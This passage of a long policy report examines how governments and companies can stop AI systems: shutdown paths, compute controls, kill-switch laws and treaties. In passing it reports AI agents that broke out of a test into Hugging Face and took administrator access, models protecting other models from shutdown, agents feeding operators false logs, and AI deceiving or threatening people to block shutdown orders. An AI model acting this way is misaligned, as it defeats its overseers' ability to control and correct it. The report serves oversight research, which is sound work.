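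The two sides settled in stages. On June 26, the Commerce Department let named organizations use Mythos 5 again, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft got it back later.

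### If Anthropic had refused

In the June case, the US government got a leading model switched off worldwide within hours of sending a letter. By Sacks's account, a legal order worked after a request had failed. But Anthropic switched the models off itself, so the case doesn't show what would have happened if the company had refused.

A company could have argued against the order. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Applying one to a model that people use over the internet was new. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that users receive answers, never the model's weights or code, and that the department had long treated cloud computing as a service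 outside these rules. The government could reply that a foreign company might collect enough answers to train a copy. Rozenshtein found the order's legal basis at least plausible, but noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access.

A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government over the order on June 23, a week before the controls ended. If Anthropic had gone to court and kept the models running in the meantime, it would have risked penalties, but the dispute could have lasted much longer than the 18 days the controls were in place. At Kessler's hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation and asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his agency had tools to limit the spread of their models. That may be enough for a company with American offices,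 customers and investors, but it would mean much less to a developer in a country that didn't recognize such an order.

The order also required less than a full stop. It restricted who could access the models, but did not require Anthropic to delete them or turn off any machines. Anthropic still had the weights, so it could restore Fable 5 the day after the controls ended. The models stayed off for 18 days because the company kept complying. Neither the government nor the models tried to take control of the machines, so we can learn little from the episode about stopping an AI system that resists.

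The tool the government chose also cut off partners in allied countries from a model they were using to find flaws in their software. That gave European and other governments a reason to want AI that Washington can't switch off.

### From the developer to the machines

Even a willing developer needs a plan for stopping its own system. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures. Few have published any. The group Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers on their public containment plans and gave OpenAI the highest score, 3 out of 5, according to ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*. Anthropic and Meta came last. The grades cover only published plans, and companies may have better private ones. One lawyer suggested that companies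 might keep plans private because a company that publishes a specific promise and then breaks it could face a claim of deceptive marketing.

If a developer won't act, the authority can turn to the cloud provider. This could work against OpenAI or Anthropic, which rent nearly all their compute, but not against Google, which is its own cloud provider. The provider may not know which of a customer's rented machines run the model in question. It also has reason to hesitate, since customers pay it to keep their programs running. Sahoo and Shenk therefore want contracts to say that a lawful stop overrides automatic recovery and doesn't count against the provider's uptime record.

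A provider might instead be too eager to shut a model down. Amazon both supplies Anthropic and competes with it, and Amazon researchers produced the report that led to the June order. Nothing in the public record shows that Amazon acted in bad faith, but a supplier that can shut down a rival's model needs supervision too.

A model may also be available through more than one company. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses in June to check whether any of their suppliers could keep sending requests to a suspended model. A stop order sent to only one company might not reach the others.

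The control plane then has to carry out the command, but its normal operation can interfere. Operators usually set the number of copies of a program that should run, and the control plane starts a new copy whenever one fails. If an engineer stops a copy without changing that number, the control plane may treat the stop as a failure and replace the copy. This can happen without anyone intending it, since the software doesn't distinguish a lawful order from a crash unless someone has designed it to.

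Some companies sell tools for this link. Axios reports that MuleSoft, which Salesforce owns, offers an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, one agent or a customer's whole account. It also blocks the logins the agent needs for its work. That should stop an agent that depends on those logins, but probably not one that has found others, as OpenAI's agents did.

If a software shutdown fails, someone can still turn off the machines. This is the most certain way to stop a program in a known building, but it also stops every other customer's programs on those machines. It becomes harder if the system runs in several buildings, and harder still if some are abroad.

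### Independent paths and shared failures

Having several ways to stop a system is safer than having one, provided they don't all fail together. If an authority has two ways to stop a system, and each fails 10% of the time independently of the other, both fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01).

Now suppose that both paths also rely on the same login service, which fails 5% of the time and disables both paths when it does. In the other 95% of cases, both paths still fail together 1% of the time, so the total chance of failure is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6%. This is about six times the chance without the shared login. The table compares some ways to reduce this risk, assuming that each path fails 10% of the time from independent causes and each login service fails 5% of the time.

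| Arrangement | Chance that every path fails |
|---|---|
| Two paths that need no login service | 1% |
| Two paths that share a login service | 6.0% |
| Three paths that share a login service | 5.1% |
| Two paths with separate login services | 2.1% |

Giving the second path its own login cuts the risk by nearly two-thirds. Adding a third path hardly helps if all three share a login. These figures assume that failures are accidental. If the company or AI system that the authority wants to stop can disable the shared login, it can block every path at any time, however reliable the login normally is.

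Sahoo and Shenk therefore define an independent path strictly. The party being corrected must be unable to alter, block, impersonate or cancel any part of the path or anything it relies on, including its login system, network route, power, staff and provider. The path must also survive the failures the authority has said it should plan for. A backup console in another building doesn't qualify if it checks passwords against the same database as the main console.

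Once an authority has chosen a control function and a deadline, four terms describe how its control can be weak or fail.

- An intervention is dependent if it passes through the systems or organizations that run the infrastructure from day to day.
- It is exposed if no independent path would be left after some combination of failures that the authority wants to be able to survive.
- A control failure occurs if the intervention misses its deadline, can't be verified or doesn't last through the follow-up period.
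- Compute-sovereignty capture occurs if no independent path can repair that failure.

For example, a regulator might require a cloud provider to be able to stop a model within an hour and keep it off for 30 days. If every order has to go through the provider's control plane, the regulator's control is dependent, and it is also exposed if there is no backup. This is true even if the provider has obeyed every order so far. If the control plane jams and the model is still running after an hour, that is a control failure. The failure is repairable if the regulator can then have the power cut without the provider's help, but if it has no such option, the result is capture.

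Sahoo and Shenk's main result is that a lawful stop that no single agent can defeat may still fail when several agents' separately approved permissions combine. They derived this by hand from a constructed model of five automated agents that follow fixed rules and don't learn or plan, and the paper includes no experiment. The result is a reason to review agents' permissions together, but it isn't evidence that real data centers have this weakness or of how often it would matter.

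OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* draws a related lesson from the break-in, that the controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack must be independent of one another. OpenAI's agents had gained administrator access, which an intruder might use to lock out the staff trying to respond.

The drawback of independent paths is that each is also another way to shut down a service that should be running. If each path had a 1% chance per year of being hacked or misused, two would roughly double the risk. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that such safeguards could weaken a system under real attack, or concentrate power in an emergency committee. The laws and chip features now under discussion involve the same trade-off, because they would give governments more ways to stop AI.

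### Showing that a system stays off

Proving that an AI system has stopped is harder than proving that it is running, because investigators have to account for every copy instead of finding just one that works. Suppose a model has 50 copies and investigators have an independent 95% chance of finding each one. They would find all 50 only about 8% of the time. Even with a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would miss at least one about 40% of the time.

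Investigators who use only the developer's records will find only the copies the developer has recorded. Sahoo and Shenk would count a stop as successful only if it covers every copy known from an independent source. Such a source might be a record of what each machine is doing, kept where neither the developer nor its AI systems can change it. Even a developer trying to stop everything can miss something, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

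The authority also has to prevent a restart. In the constructed model, people who can see a forbidden program and log in to stop it may have to stop it repeatedly, because the software that restarts programs still has permission to restart it. They can prevent this by removing that permission before or when they stop the program. But then the software can no longer restart legitimate programs that crash, such as a hospital's records system.

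Deleting every stored copy of the weights would be more final, but it is rarely the right first step because it destroys evidence about what went wrong and is hard to undo if the alarm was false. In the Fable 5 case, the dispute lasted 18 days and Anthropic was able to fix the flaw. Deletion would have meant losing the model permanently.

### Models that anyone can download

None of this works for a model whose weights are already public. Rozenshtein explains that anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run their own copy. The copy doesn't need the developer's servers, so the developer can't switch it off, and the developer usually has no list of who has copies. Even if an order got 99.9% of 100,000 downloaded copies deleted, 100 would remain, and their owners could make more.

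The developer also cannot correct faults in a model that people have already downloaded. Anthropic could add a filter to Fable 5 for every user at once because all requests pass through systems it controls or supplies. The developer of an open model can publish a safer version, but people can keep the old one. The law may not help much either. According to Harvard Law Review, US export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which would probably include many openly published models.

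Authorities can still limit the damage. Websites can remove the files, which slows new downloads, and cloud companies can refuse to run the model. The largest open models need expensive machines, so a government could look for the few places that run them on a large scale. Smaller models are harder to find. In November, Willison (2026) described running Qwen 3.8 27B, which can help interpret other models' weights, on a laptop.

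The same property makes open models useful to people defending themselves. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents, according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. No provider could have withdrawn that model mid-investigation, while the partners who relied on Mythos 5 in June lost it overnight. A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights has to weigh this benefit against losing any chance to recall them later.

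### Last-resort options

If a dangerous AI system had already spread around the world, governments might consider measures that would harm nearly everyone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), from the research organization RAND, examines three such measures that the United States might in theory carry out quickly and alone. The paper assumes that the AI threatens human well-being on a catastrophic scale.

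The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. It would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, the effect on data centers is very uncertain, because a metal-clad building without windows weakens the pulse about tenfold. The attack would probably do more harm to power grids, which people need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers could also mistake it for a first strike.

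Shutting down the internet would make it harder for the AI to spread and coordinate its copies. It would also disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, and the shutdown would probably be incomplete. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private links. Disconnecting it physically would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites in many countries. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses might be easier, since nine of the twelve organizations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies of its records would keep many lookups working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need the names.

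The third option is to release other AI programs to fight the rogue one, either by using up the computing power it needs or by finding and deleting its copies. Vermeer considers this relatively more likely to work, but highly speculative. These programs would have an advantage if governments gave them whole data centers to run on while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power. However, a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might itself escape control, and restricting it to prevent that might make it lose. The experiments in which AI models protected other models from shutdown are another reason for caution.

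Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has spread worldwide, which makes prevention more important, and that governments need to plan and coordinate before a crisis. The paper is preliminary and deliberately leaves out local measures. Vermeer suggests that cutting the power to a group of data centers or a region would probably be better than a nuclear electromagnetic pulse when authorities know where an AI is running. That option depends on finding the system while it is still confined to places the authorities can reach.

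## Laws and hardware features meant to keep AI stoppable

People can copy a model's weights in minutes, but somebody has to make, ship, house and power every chip that runs them. Many proposals for keeping AI stoppable therefore start with hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the standard case for this approach, arguing that four properties make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or finished models.

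- Compute is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in large, power-hungry buildings.
- It is excludable, because a seller can withhold a chip and a cloud provider can close an account, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.
- It is quantifiable, because a provider that bills by the hour can work out roughly how many operations a customer has run.
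- Few companies supply it, and at some steps, such as the most advanced lithography, there is only one.

Controls on AI chips for data centers could leave ordinary computers unaffected. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022, these chips made up less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

Chips have been compared with uranium, which inspectors have tracked for decades using serial numbers, site visits and remote monitoring. But chips are harder to detect at a border because they aren't radioactive. Stealing a model's weights also lets a thief skip the expensive training, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still needs the uranium.

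### How better algorithms weaken the case

Controls on compute work best when a dangerous model needs a lot of it, but better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed. If the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two-thirds a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ next year and 3.7 × 10²⁴ in three years. A law that covers only models above 10²⁶ operations would soon miss new models as capable as the ones it first covered.

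Sastry and colleagues foresaw this and argued that the most capable models at any given time would still need the most compute, so regulators could find the few companies building them.

New evidence from Anthropic weakens that answer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, the company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that most of the Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Many used considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic staff confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. A commenter there pointed out that "most" does not rule out the largest models having used more.

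About 39,000 H100s could do 10²⁶ operations in 100 days if they ran at the speed Sastry and colleagues assume. Those chips would provide about 3% of the compute Anthropic was using in December 2025. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only 3,900 chips, which would be much easier to hide or to rent unnoticed.

Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Developers also need it to run experiments and serve customers. Counting a company's chips is therefore still a good way to identify frontier developers, even though the number of operations in one training run no longer identifies frontier models well.

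Some dangerous models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used fewer than 10²³ operations. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Sastry and colleagues accept that controls on compute can't reliably prevent such cases. They want society to prepare defenses during the delay that controls create.

### Reporting thresholds

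The mildest measure requires developers to tell the government when they train a large model. Reporting doesn't stop the training, but officials learn from it whom to contact. In 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to notify the European Commission. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below the states' threshold, while the EU's probably covers more of them.

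Legislators could lower the compute threshold, but a much lower one would cover many harmless models. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds at least once a year. A threshold based on money has a similar problem. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, covers systems whose computing power would cost more than $100 million at cloud prices. At $5.60 an hour for an H100, the price Sastry and colleagues used, $100 million buys about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations. At $2 an hour, the same money would buy 5.3 × 10²⁵, so cheaper chips would exempt more models from the law while better algorithms made those models more capable.

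### Customer checks by cloud providers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that companies renting out AI chips be required to check who their customers are, as banks must before moving large sums. Once a customer approached a threshold of total computing operations, the provider would verify the identities of the company, its directors and its ultimate owners. The provider would also ask what the compute was for, keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile set by the government.

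Providers already have most of the information they need for this, because they bill by the hour and know how a customer's chips are networked. They wouldn't have to read the customer's code or data. Providers can cut a customer off at any time, so the scheme could stop a model already running on rented machines. Egan and Heim suggest that companies using their own data centers might keep similar records, since the scheme would otherwise miss developers such as Google.

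The checks might also catch an AI system that tries to rent machines for itself. Egan and Heim mention this only in a footnote, but identity checks have since proved a real obstacle for models trying to copy themselves. A system could still get around them by using a customer's stolen account, as criminals do with bank accounts.

When US banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers evaded the rule by splitting their money into smaller amounts. An AI developer could likewise start training a model with one provider, then move the weights to another to finish. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information, with safeguards for privacy. Banks also largely ignored the reporting rules from 1972 until 1985, when the government fined the Bank of Boston $500,000.

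Legitimate customers would pay some of the cost. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a far smaller burden for cloud providers, because only a handful of customers would cross the threshold. That is less certain if governments have to lower the threshold to keep up with better algorithms.

By December 2026, US policy had moved somewhat towards customer checks, but mainly to keep chips from foreign rivals. New export rules announced in November require overseas data centers that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify the end users, according to V³ Aware's *Trump administration issues end-user ID rule for overseas data centers*. The Cloud Security Act, a bill introduced in June, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS's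 *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026)). Regulators would not learn from either measure what American developers were running in the United States.

### Location checks and other chip features

Verifying chips' locations would help governments find smuggled hardware. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to track advanced AI chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips.

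The signals work because nothing travels faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Light covers about 200 kilometers of optical fiber per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometers away. A smuggler can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting its secret key.

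In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately told him the company could meet them. Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

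In November, senators were considering adding the bill and two others to the annual defense bill. On December 3, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export measures, led by a ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congress had not yet voted on the package.

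Knowing a chip's location doesn't stop what runs on it. Sastry and colleagues discuss three features that could.

| Feature | How it works | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Expiring license | The chip stops or slows down unless a regulator renews a signed digital certificate | Any program on the chip |
| Networking limit | The chip exchanges data at full speed only with a fixed group of other chips | Training runs that need a larger cluster |
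| Multiparty control | The chip starts a large job only after several parties have signed it | A risky training run, before it begins |

The license works like a dead man's switch, because the chips stop if the regulator does not renew it. A 30-day license could let a dangerous program run for up to a month after the regulator decided to stop it. A one-hour license would shorten that delay, but a failure of the renewal service would then shut down every licensed data center within the hour, including those that hospitals rely on.

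Sastry and colleagues call these features highly speculative and warn that hackers or a misaligned AI system could use a remote shutdown mechanism to disable other people's chips. In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in its H20 chip, the company denied there were any and argued that kill switches in chips would help hackers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object, because foreign customers may not buy chips that the US government can turn off.

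These features would also take years to matter. They would have to be built into chips from the start, so requiring them in 2027 would give a government no such control over the chips already in use. But the stock of compute is growing so fast that new chips could soon make up most of it.

### Legal duties to be able to shut down

A legislature can instead require developers to keep a working off switch and let them decide how to build it. California nearly did this in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer would have needed the ability to stop the training and every copy of the model under its control. Companies that ran large computing clusters would have needed a way to shut down the machines their customers were using.

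Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures support that part of his objection. However, the laws that followed mostly kept the threshold and dropped the shutdown duty.

| Law or bill | Operative words | Effect on stopping AI | Status in December 2026 |
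|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "promptly enact a full shutdown" | Developer must be able to stop training and all copies it controls | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | "write, implement, comply with" a safety framework | No shutdown duty; developer reports serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Report incidents within "seventy-two hours" | No shutdown duty | Takes effect in January 2027 |
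| EU AI Act, Article 14 | "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | A person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to halt it safely | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | "stop generation" of illegal content (in translation) | Provider must act on illegal output; regulators can order a service suspended | In force |
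| US AI Kill Switch Act | "Shut down such technology" | Developer must be able to stop the system, and the government can order it to | In a House committee |

The first version of New York's law also barred developers from releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but the amendments removed this ban. The European article is the only one here that requires an off switch built into the system. It covers high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and gives control of the switch to the organization using the system, so it does little about a frontier model that its developer runs internally. Europe's separate power to have a model withdrawn from the market also relies on the developer to act.

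### The AI Kill Switch Act

Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face break-in. One supporter, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, said no law yet guaranteed that companies could shut down their most powerful models (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

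Under the bill, a company would have to be able to stop its model from answering requests, cut off individual users or all of them, and shut the system down. It would also have to report serious incidents within 15 days, including those in which a model interferes with a lawful shutdown, hides its actions from a monitor, or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown.

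After an order, the company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users as far as practicable and confirm that it had complied. The department would then have to check, for example by inspecting the site. This check is a strength of the bill because the company wouldn't be the only judge of whether the system had stopped.

But the bill might not have covered the incident that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others, and a model OpenAI had not released carried out most of the break-in. It also excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and this one began in a test (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). That exclusion arguably doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's test was no longer controlled once the agents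 had got out. SB 1047 would have avoided part of this problem because its duty began before training.

The bill may also leave a gap for new models. It covers a company only if the company earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. If "the technology" means one particular model, a model released in March would have no earnings from the year before. The department could close this gap, since the bill requires it to update the definitions every year.

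Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. Anthropic was spending over $100 million a day on compute in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer could afford to pay for some time. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court, which is probably the more serious threat.

At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Congress was also considering the FRONTIER Act, which as introduced would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors later summarized a revised version that would let states keep more protective laws, but the revised text had not been published.

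### Emergency powers over data centers

If a developer can't or won't stop its model, a government might try to cut power to the machines running it. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do this both quickly and legally. The paper considers a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a true catastrophe, and assumes that investigators can identify the machines involved.

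In one example, a mid-sized company licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into several hundred organizations, including hospitals, and begins to extract money. It feeds the company false logs, so nobody there notices. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the machines. Only the data center's operator is left to stop the agent, and it may be unwilling to act or impossible to reach.

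Colgan and colleagues think the realistic way to stop an agent in a data center is a court order to the operator, which takes time. Cutting the building's network links would mean reaching many private companies, and the agent could continue if even one connection were missed. Cutting grid power is the last resort and may not work. In two recent events, data centers that lost their grid connection kept running on backup power, so an order to the electricity company would have to come with an order to turn off the generators.

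A capable AI system might also thwart such orders by deceiving or threatening the people who would request them, or by tampering with the systems that carry them out. Officials would have to prepare for many more sites than the few that can train frontier models, because running a model takes far less compute than training it.

Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop an AI system and neglecting how to do it. Drills could help, because an authority that had practiced with an operator would at least know whom to call, where the generators were and which other customers would lose service.

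Other emergency laws could form part of a system for shutting down AI. A 2025 Texas law requires large new electricity users, including data centers, to be able to cut their demand when the grid runs short. But the law is meant to protect the grid, so a data center can comply while keeping its AI running on generators. In Britain, the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill of November 2025 proposed to regulate large data centers as essential services and let ministers give operators binding directions for national security. As introduced, the bill contained no specific duty to shut down AI.

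### International agreements to limit or halt AI

A national shutdown law has little effect if a developer can move its work abroad. Some researchers therefore want countries to agree on a limit to training compute and to verify each other's compliance. No such agreement was in force in December 2026.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to prevent the creation of superintelligence, published one of the most detailed drafts in November 2025. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. On Sastry and colleagues' assumptions, 16 H100s would need almost seven years to do 10²⁴ operations, so it would be hard to break the training limit on an unmonitored cluster.

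Inspectors would need to know how many chips a country had and what ran on them, without learning military or commercial secrets. Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem and developed "information barriers", which reveal only whether a warhead meets the terms of a treaty. A chip might likewise keep a protected record of its work and send inspectors a single bit showing whether it had complied. Nobody has shown that this would work against a government determined to cheat.

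Better algorithms are a greater threat to a treaty than to a national reporting rule, because a violator could use a small hidden cluster to overtake countries that kept to the limit. backslashN raises this problem for Plan A, a proposed framework that would let countries share advances in algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If most frontier Claude models needed less than 10²⁶ operations, the clusters that need monitoring may be smaller than the plan assumed. To address this, the draft treaty also restricts research on more efficient training, but inspectors would find that research far harder to detect than chips.

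Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Pretraining loss reflects better algorithms, but it does not capture abilities that a model gains through reinforcement learning. It is also harder to verify from outside than a count of chips.

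A complete halt has some political support. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of American adults said AI development should pause, and a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. A halt in one country would leave foreign developers free to continue, which is the main argument for a treaty. The main argument against one is that every country would have to trust the inspections even though each would have a great deal to gain from cheating.

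### Who holds the switch

Any power to stop AI could also be used to silence critics, help a favored company or disable an opponent's systems. Sastry and colleagues warn that government control over compute could help entrench authoritarian regimes. Frazier says it is dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

One safeguard is to require several key holders to agree before a shutdown. Suppose each has a 1% chance of wrongly ordering a shutdown in a given year, and a 10% chance of refusing or being unreachable in a real emergency. If they act independently, the risks are as follows.

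| Who has to agree | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a necessary shutdown fails |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 1% | 10% |
| Any one of three | 3% | 0.1% |
| Any two of three | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.0001% | 27% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree is better than relying on one in both respects. But the advantage depends on the officials' independence, and three whom the same president can dismiss may all give in to the same pressure. The AI Kill Switch Act provides less protection, because the secretary of homeland security would have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence but wouldn't need their agreement, and all three serve the president. A judge, an official from another party or an allied government would be a stronger check.

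Requiring several parties to sign off on a training run would stop a reckless company from acting alone, but it would also let any one party block useful research. Sastry and colleagues compare this requirement with the locks on nuclear weapons, which need more than one authorized person to open.

As another safeguard, the Kill Switch Act would give a company 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider its order and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The order would stay in force while the department decided, and if the department didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. Keeping the order in force makes sense for a model that is attacking hospitals, since a company could otherwise delay a shutdown by appealing. But a government acting in bad faith could keep a lawful service offline for weeks before a court ruled.

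A law could still let the government act quickly but reduce this danger if each order expired after a set period, such as seven days, unless a judge renewed it. The government would then have to justify a long shutdown in court, which it never had to do during the 18 days that Fable 5 was unavailable. The bill does require a report to Congress after every order. Sastry and colleagues would add inspectors general within the regulator, firm limits on what the regulator may demand, and protection for whistleblowers.

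Legitimate users need protection too. The bill tells the department to consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving users to an earlier version. That last option works only if the earlier version still runs and doesn't share the fault.

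## Preventing any one company or country from monopolizing AI infrastructure

Competition law can keep AI infrastructure divided among several companies, but it usually aims for lower prices and better products, which don't by themselves make AI easier to correct. Two cloud companies might compete on price while running the same model on chips from the same factory, so a fault in the model would affect both companies' customers. A competition measure makes AI easier to correct if it gives customers an alternative when an authority stops a system, or if it lets someone other than the developer stop it.

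### Competition remedies

Merger control can stop a company from buying its rivals or suppliers. In 2020, Nvidia agreed to pay $40 billion for Arm, whose chip designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the deal, and Nvidia abandoned it in 2022. But cloud companies have mostly invested in AI developers instead of buying them, and merger law is poorly suited to such partnerships. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority looked into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for over a year before deciding in March 2025 that the merger rules didn't apply, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. Merger control also doesn't apply to a company that grows by building its own data centers.

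A more drastic remedy would forbid cloud companies from owning frontier AI developers, which would separate Google's cloud business from Google DeepMind. Congress imposed a similar rule on railroads in 1906, when it barred them from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railroad that also mined coal could deny railcars to rival mines.

Requiring AI developers and cloud providers to be separate companies would probably do more to keep AI systems and their builders open to correction than any other competition remedy. Google owns both its models and the machines they run on. If an independent cloud company owned those machines, it could cut off a developer that ignored a court. However, the cloud company would still have money at stake, and Google would lose the advantage of designing its chips and models together.

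Governments can require a company to serve its rivals without changing who owns the infrastructure. In 1912, the US Supreme Court ordered the railroads that jointly controlled the terminals at St. Louis to let competitors use them on fair terms. A similar duty might keep SpaceX from taking back the Colossus 1 data center just to hurt Anthropic. But a cloud provider that fears a lawsuit for refusing service may hesitate to cut off a dangerous customer, so the duty needs an exception for lawful stop orders. Someone other than the provider should decide when the exception applies, because the provider could otherwise use safety as an excuse to shut out a rival.

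Data portability, the ability to take one's data to another provider, makes it easier for a hospital to switch off a faulty system. But it also means a developer cut off by one cloud company could move its model to another more quickly. A stop order would therefore have to cover every provider the developer might use.

### What regulators have done so far

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished an inquiry into the country's cloud market in July 2025. Its *Cloud services market investigation* recommended giving priority to investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft have "strategic market status", which would allow binding rules, but the CMA's board chose voluntary measures. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026) puts Amazon's and Microsoft's shares of British cloud spending at up to 40% each. The two companies agreed to waive, for at least 180 days, the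 fees for moving data out when a customer switches provider, and to connect their data centers directly to each other's and to Google's. The CMA found no material progress on Microsoft's software licensing. Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some key programs than it charges customers of its own cloud.

In October 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) concluded that AWS and Microsoft could do more to address barriers in cloud services and kept open the possibility of a full cloud investigation, according to Reuters' *AWS, Microsoft can do more to address cloud services barriers* (2026). It also proposed giving Microsoft's business software strategic market status, with a final decision due by February 13, 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026). The software case may matter more for correction than the cloud inquiry because Microsoft is building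 AI agents into office programs that most British organizations already use, and it also supplies many of the services that control who can log in.

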